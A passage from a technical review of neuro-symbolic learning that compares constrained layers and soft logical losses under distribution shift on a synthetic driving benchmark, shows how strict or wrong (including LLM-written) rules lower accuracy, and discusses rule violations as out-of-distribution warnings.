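### An ambulance in a synthetic city

Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, which has the same actions, concepts and ordinary rules but uses computer-generated pictures of a crossroads. The generator first picks the actions, then a combination of concepts that leads to them, then the objects in the scene, and finally renders the picture. This lets the user decide which combinations appear in training and which appear only in the test.

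Their experiment used 6,820 training pictures, 1,464 in-distribution test pictures and 1,000 out-of-distribution pictures. The out-of-distribution test is the ambulance example: in an emergency, different rules apply to stopping and turning, and the vehicle may cross a red light. (As printed, both the old and the new rule apply only when there is no emergency, which must be a misprint.)

The experiment compared DeepProbLog and LTN with three systems that don't use the written rules. A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts and learns to predict the actions from them. It received concept labels for about 700 pictures, covering nine important concepts such as "red light" and "person". A plain network predicts the actions directly. The third system predicts them from the features of CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives average F1 out of 100 over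 ten training runs, with standard deviations for the out-of-distribution scores.

| System | Actions, in-distribution | Concepts, in-distribution | Actions, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 ± 9 |
| LTN | 82 | 46 | 72 ± 6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 45 ± 5 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 ± 19 |
| Network on CLIP features | 90 | 43 | 81 ± 6 |

All five systems did worse under the shift. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and LTN 10, although the two had started out almost level.

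The concept scores are worse than they look, because a system that always gave the same answer for a concept, whatever the picture, could score up to 50. This assumes that the measure weights "yes" and "no" equally, as this kind of average normally does. DeepProbLog also used only about 14% as many combinations of concepts as it should have. For the plain network and CLIP, the concept scores come from a separate probe of the network's internal features, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that such a probe can miss concepts that the network represents.

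DeepProbLog's wrong actions must come from wrong concepts. In SDD-OIA the concepts always determine the actions, so an exact layer with the right rule and the right concepts would make no mistakes. DeepProbLog's score of 62 therefore reflects errors in identifying the concepts in the scenes. The layer's actions are consistent with its own concepts by construction, in emergencies as well as on ordinary drives. Bortolotti and colleagues report no violation rates for the other systems.

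The change of rule may not have caused the whole drop. The plain network and the CLIP network scored nearly the same on familiar pictures, and neither has a written rule to replace. If the out-of-distribution pictures were of the same kind as the training pictures, both should have lost about the same amount, but the plain network lost 46 points and CLIP lost 9. The new pictures probably differ too, perhaps because they contain unfamiliar combinations of concepts, and CLIP may cope better because it was trained on so many other pictures. Some of DeepProbLog's errors may therefore come from misreading unusual scenes rather than from shortcuts learned in training.

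The CLIP result also raises doubts about the two methods that use rules. Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain how they applied the emergency rule to the systems without rules. If they only compared those systems' usual predictions with the new correct actions, the old and new rules must agree on most of these scenes, because CLIP scored 81. In that case, DeepProbLog did worse with written rules than a network without any, though the comparison is unfair because CLIP had a much larger training set.

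The concept bottleneck is the only system here trained with concept labels, and it learned the best concepts but had the worst out-of-distribution score. This doesn't show that concept labels are useless under shift, because the system scored only 60 on actions even on familiar pictures. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute that score to the simple linear layer that turns concepts into actions. Testing DeepProbLog with and without concept labels on the emergency scenes would have been more informative.

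### The exact layer did not do better

SDD-OIA has the only measured comparison under shift between an exact layer and a soft method on these tasks. LTN, the soft method, scored 72, and DeepProbLog, the exact layer, scored 62. The gap is about three times its standard error, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain it. Both systems used the same base network, but the researchers chose the training settings separately for each. The comparison covers one synthetic dataset with one change of rule and leaves out the semantic loss, so it is weak evidence that soft training is better in general, but better evidence that an exact layer gives no protection against this kind of failure.

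Wrong concepts are the most likely common cause. The two methods had similar concept scores, and the calculation for the pedestrian picture shows why neither method penalizes wrong concepts. But the average concept score doesn't predict which method performs better, since LTN's was slightly lower than DeepProbLog's. Which concepts a network confuses matters more. Confusing pedestrians with red lights could kill someone, but a network can mix up two kinds of obstacle without harm if the ambulance has to stop for both.

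The system's confidence is little help in spotting the problem. According to Takemura and colleagues, van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks which treat concepts as independent can't properly represent uncertainty about combinations of them. In the pedestrian picture, a network might give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. If the two are independent, the probability of stopping is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Raising either concept to 0.95 brings it to 0.975, so training pushes the network towards high confidence in at least one concept, possibly the wrong one. A network without the independence assumption could give 0.5 to "only a red light" and 0.5 to "only a pedestrian". The probability of stopping would then be 1, and the two 0.5s would still show the uncertainty about the reason.

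Another response is to return several possible answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, describe a method that can be added to a trained DeepProbLog or LTN model. It produces a set of plausible labels and a set of plausible concepts, then removes any label that doesn't follow from the remaining concepts and any concept combination that doesn't lead to a remaining label. If the rules are correct and complete, the sets contain the true label and the true concepts with at least a minimum probability, which depends on levels the user picks. The method needs extra examples with known labels and concepts to set the size of the sets, and the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as those examples. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a new city, or pairings of digits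 that the examples left out.

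## When the constraint is wrong for the new data, or its violation was a warning

In the driving and digit tasks, the rules were true, but the networks applied them to incorrect concepts. New data can also make a rule false, and a constrained layer then excludes the correct answer. This can't happen on the Oxford videos, because Giunchiglia and colleagues deleted every rule that an annotation broke. Khan and colleagues likewise revised the rules for American streets. When a car meets something new on the road, nobody has revised the rules for it beforehand.

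### What a false rule costs

One Oxford rule states that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Suppose a delivery robot rolls over a crossing, so the correct labels are "small vehicle" and "crossing". The network recognises it well, giving 0.8 to "small vehicle", 0.2 to "pedestrian" and 0.9 to "crossing". If the agent and the action are independent, SPL changes the probabilities like this:

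| Prediction | Network | After SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle, crossing | 0.72 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, crossing | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Small vehicle, not crossing | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Pedestrian, not crossing | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The network's own prediction is correct, but the layer changes it to a pedestrian who is crossing. That mistake is fairly harmless, since the car should stop either way. But if the network had given "crossing" a score of 0.7, its prediction would still have been correct, and the layer would have changed it to a small vehicle that isn't crossing. The car might then have kept going.

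Let q be the share of new inputs whose true label set is inadmissible. The layer never returns an inadmissible set, so it gets all of these inputs wrong:

exact match = (1 − q) × (exact match on the other inputs) ≤ 1 − q

If the rules exclude the truth for 5% of inputs, exact match can't exceed 95%, however good the network is.

A network without the layer has no such ceiling, but it may not do better in practice. Suppose the network gets a share r of the exceptions right, and the layer would correct wrong predictions on a share g of all inputs. If the layer leaves admissible predictions alone, adding it changes exact match by g − q × r, where q is the share of inputs that are exceptions. With g at 4% and q at 5%, the layer helps if the network gets less than 80% of the exceptions right.

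A network trained only on data in which the rule held has had little chance to learn the exceptions, so r may be low. A soft loss probably lowers r further, because it penalises exactly the label sets that break the rule. The soft-loss model can still label the robot correctly, but training with the rule has pushed it towards the wrong answer.

### Constraints written by language models

The closest thing to a measurement comes from rules that were wrong from the start. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write logical formulas from written descriptions of 18 tasks, including ROAD-R labels, 4×4 Sudoku boards and small Warcraft maps. They then trained networks with the formulas from three of the language models, using either SPL or the semantic loss.

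These are specification errors. They can serve as a proxy for a change of rules, but the true rules are the same in training and testing, and all the test data are in-distribution.

A generated formula that is not equivalent to the true one may admit some incorrect label sets (too loose), exclude some correct ones (too strict), or do both. When the descriptions spelled out every rule, 37 of the 41 usable formulas were equivalent to the true ones. With shorter descriptions, only 22 of 40 were, and Bortolotti and colleagues could not classify two of the others.

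The table shows the average change in F1 for the shorter descriptions, in points out of 100, compared with the same method using the true formula. The averages are calculated from the published results for each task.

| Generated formula | Number of formulas | SPL | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22 | −6 | +1 |
| Looser | 4 | −4 | +3 |
| Stricter | 3 | −30 | −13 |
| Both mistakes | 9 | −28 | −10 |

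Formulas that excluded correct answers lowered SPL's score more than twice as much as they lowered the score of networks trained with the semantic loss. That fits the bound, since SPL can't return an excluded answer and those networks can. But they still lost at least ten points on average. In training, the semantic loss pushed the network away from correct labels while the ordinary loss pulled it towards them, and the trained network often satisfied neither loss.

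The six-point drop for formulas equivalent to the true one comes mostly from Sudoku, where SPL lost between 23 and 49 points. Without Sudoku, the average loss is about one point. The paper doesn't explain this, but a differently written formula may compile into a different circuit, which would change the parameters SPL has to learn. Small differences in the SPL column are therefore weak evidence of whether a formula was right.

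The same problem appears on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Formulas that admitted about 19 times too many label sets lowered SPL's score by six or seven points, but exactly correct formulas from the detailed descriptions lowered it just as much. The looseness itself seems to have done no harm, presumably because the network learned from examples to avoid the extra label sets. On unfamiliar data the network might not avoid them, and the layer would allow them.

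When the formula was right, the semantic loss barely changed F1. With the detailed descriptions, the average difference from an unconstrained network was between zero and two points for each of the three language models. The loss sometimes improved compliance much more. The share of valid outputs rose from 6% to between 88% and 97% on sushi rankings, and from 11% to at most 42% on Sudoku.

### A formula that admits 2% of the correct answers

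The most extreme formula admits only 2% of the correct label sets. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote it from the detailed description. The formula applies to pairs of pictures with two shapes in each. The network labels the shape and colour of every object, and the labels must show that the pictures share a pattern, for example that each contains two objects of the same colour.

With this formula, SPL's F1 fell from 81 to 70. Correct formulas from the other two language models also lowered SPL's F1 by four or five points on this task, so the strictness may account for only six or seven of the 11 points. The semantic loss lowered F1 by about five points compared with the unconstrained network, and the rate of violations of the true rule rose from 34% to 58%. Given the shorter description, the other two language models also wrote formulas that admit 2%. With those formulas, SPL's F1 fell by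 36 and 26 points, and the semantic loss lowered F1 by nine points both times.

The layer can reach an F1 of 70 even though it excludes 98% of the correct label sets, because F1 is computed from individual labels and a label set the layer allows can match most of the 24 labels in the true one. If the test examples were spread evenly over the correct label sets, the layer could get at most 2% of the examples entirely right.

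The bound depends on how often the excluded answers occur, and excluding even one can reduce performance. In a chest X-ray task, four possible findings determine a severity level, so there are 16 correct label sets. One formula allowed 15 of them (94%). With that formula, F1 fell by 27 points for SPL and 21 for the semantic loss. The paper doesn't identify the missing case, but a scan with no findings is a plausible candidate because such scans are probably common.

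A constrained layer guarantees compliance only with the formula as written, so a wrong formula can also lead it to break the true rules. On ROAD-R, Qwen3-8B's formula from the shorter description made both mistakes. Every prediction from the SPL built on that formula satisfied it but broke the true rules. The unconstrained network broke the true rules in 35% of its predictions, and the network trained with the semantic loss and the same formula broke them in 62%.

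In these experiments, the training labels contradicted every formula that excluded the correct answers to training examples. Checking the formulas against those labels, as Giunchiglia and colleagues did in Oxford, would have exposed the errors, and the ordinary loss kept pushing the network towards the right answers. If a real change made a rule false only after training, the training labels would be consistent with the rule, so the check would find no error. The ordinary loss and the semantic loss would then both train the network to avoid answers that later become correct, so the semantic loss would probably have a smaller advantage over SPL than in the table.

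### Violations as signs of an unfamiliar input

A network without a constrained layer would label the delivery robot as a crossing vehicle and break a rule. That violation is useful because it shows that either the network or the rule is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) uses violations to detect inputs unlike the training data.

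Their main example is a set of German traffic signs of 43 types. The detector works in three steps:

1. Three separate networks identify the sign's type, colour and shape.
2. A logic program checks the combination against rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Of the 1,720 possible combinations, only 43 are valid. If the combination is invalid, the detector marks the image as unfamiliar.
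3. If the combination is valid, the detector uses the networks' confidence. The lower their highest class probabilities, the more unfamiliar the image counts as.

Japan's stop signs, for instance, are red triangles. If the networks read one correctly, the detector raises an alarm because the German rule requires an octagon. A constrained layer with the same rule would have to change the type, colour or shape so that its output described a valid German sign.

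Kirchheim and colleagues found that the detector did significantly better on traffic signs than existing methods, and better than the same three networks without the rules. The unfamiliar images were textures, scenes and everyday objects.

In a follow-up, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) re-ran the detector on traffic signs and also tested it on photographs of faces. The table uses these newer figures. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50. The false-alarm columns give the percentage of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

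| Detector | Signs, AUROC | Signs, false alarms | Faces, AUROC | Faces, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 86.17 | 93.76 | 51.06 | 91.64 |
| Confidence only | 99.80 | 0.86 | 83.43 | 43.09 |
| Confidence and strict rules | 99.85 | 0.48 | 54.46 | 76.55 |
| Confidence and weighted rules | 99.89 | 0.54 | 90.42 | 24.84 |

For a check that only answers yes or no, an AUROC of 86 means it flags unfamiliar images about 72 percentage points more often than familiar ones. So on traffic signs, broken rules alone are a strong signal that an image is unfamiliar. The false-alarm figure of 94% is so high because a yes-or-no check has no threshold to adjust. If it catches fewer than 95% of the unfamiliar images, the only way to reach 95% is to flag everything.

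Adding the rules to the confidence scores cut false alarms from 0.86% to 0.48%. But confidence alone was already almost perfect, because pictures of bedrooms look nothing like traffic signs. Signs from another country would be a harder test and more relevant to a car, but neither paper reports one.

### When violations carry little information

The strict rules made a reasonable detector almost useless on faces. Traffic law fixes the colour of a stop sign, but few rules about faces lack exceptions. Kirchheim and Ortmeier searched 702 candidate rules for those that best separated faces from other images, and selected five, including "everyone is young" and "anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair". A detector that rejects every face breaking one of these rules will reject many ordinary faces.

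Their alternative, a Markov logic network, learns a weight for each rule from familiar data and adds that weight to an image's outlier score when the image breaks the rule. In the traffic-sign system, for example, the rule that a stop sign is octagonal has a weight of about 4.89. A weight can also be negative, so breaking a rule that familiar faces usually break can make an image look more normal. On faces, combining the weighted rules with confidence scores raised AUROC from 83 to 90.

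A violation is therefore a warning only if familiar inputs rarely cause one. The original ROAD-R detectors broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions on familiar streets, so a violation by one of them is almost no evidence that the car has met something new. Suppose instead that 1% of familiar inputs and 73% of unfamiliar ones break a rule, which matches the gap for traffic signs. If one input in 100 is unfamiliar, about 42% of violations will come from unfamiliar inputs.

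The networks' mistakes also need to be independent. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the traffic-sign test with a shared feature extractor and small separate classifiers for type, colour and shape. The AUROC of the strict rules alone fell from 86 to 48, and that of confidence combined with strict rules fell from nearly 100 to 57. Confidence combined with weighted rules scored 98.9, slightly below the 99.1 of confidence alone.

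Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected shared features to cause correlated errors. If one network mistakes a poster for a stop sign, the shared features may also lead it to label the poster red and octagonal, which breaks no rule. But correlated errors can't be the whole explanation, because adding the strict check can lower the combined score only by rejecting familiar images, and the score fell so much that the check must have rejected many of them. Whatever the cause, the result matters for systems like the ROAD-R detectors, which predict all their labels from shared features.

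An input that breaks no rule may still be unfamiliar, as most broadcast-news sentences were for the newswire-trained parser that Lee and colleagues tested.

Violations can also reveal mistakes on familiar inputs. Kirchheim and colleagues tested rules such as "a gibbon is a lesser ape" and "an ape is not a monkey" on photographs of primates. The network misclassified 46.8% of the familiar photographs that the rules rejected, compared with 18.6% of all familiar photographs. It classified the other rejected photographs correctly, so one of the other networks must have made a mistake. Overall, though, the rule-based detectors often did worse on primates than methods without rules.

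Adding a rule to a strict detector can make it reject more inputs but never fewer, so a detector with hundreds of rules may reject nearly everything. Kirchheim and colleagues regard such a system as unusable rather than unsafe.

### Repairing the output and keeping the warning

A constrained layer removes violations before anyone sees them. To keep the warning, engineers can store the network's raw output or record how much the layer changed it. With the MaxSAT correction used on ROAD-R, the total penalty of the reversed labels would measure that change. The Sudoku design by Kong and colleagues already produces a warning, because a program checks the network's board before a solver replaces it. Counting the failed checks would take almost no extra work.

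SPL computes a similar number, Z(x), which is the total probability that the raw network gives to admissible label sets. For the delivery robot, Z is 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.28, so the network put 72% of its probability on label sets that the rules forbid. Bortolotti and colleagues use Z to renormalise SPL's output and to calculate the semantic loss, but they don't test it as an alarm.

A low Z, the total probability the network gives to admissible predictions before renormalisation, might not be a reliable warning if the network trains with the layer in place. Suppose the network gives the three admissible predictions 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 instead of 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, and moves the rest to the forbidden one. Z halves to 0.14, but the renormalised output is the same. The training loss depends only on that output, so it doesn't discourage the network from giving forbidden label sets a high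 probability on ordinary inputs. Z is easier to interpret when engineers add the layer after training, because ordinary training rewards the network for giving the correct label sets a high probability. In either case, they would need to measure how low Z usually falls on familiar data before treating a low value as an alarm.

An alarm doesn't show whether the network or the rule is at fault, but a log of which rule each raw prediction broke can help. If a prediction breaks the crossing rule once in heavy rain, the network has probably misread the scene. If predictions break it every morning for the same sort of small vehicle, someone should look at the footage and consider changing the rule.
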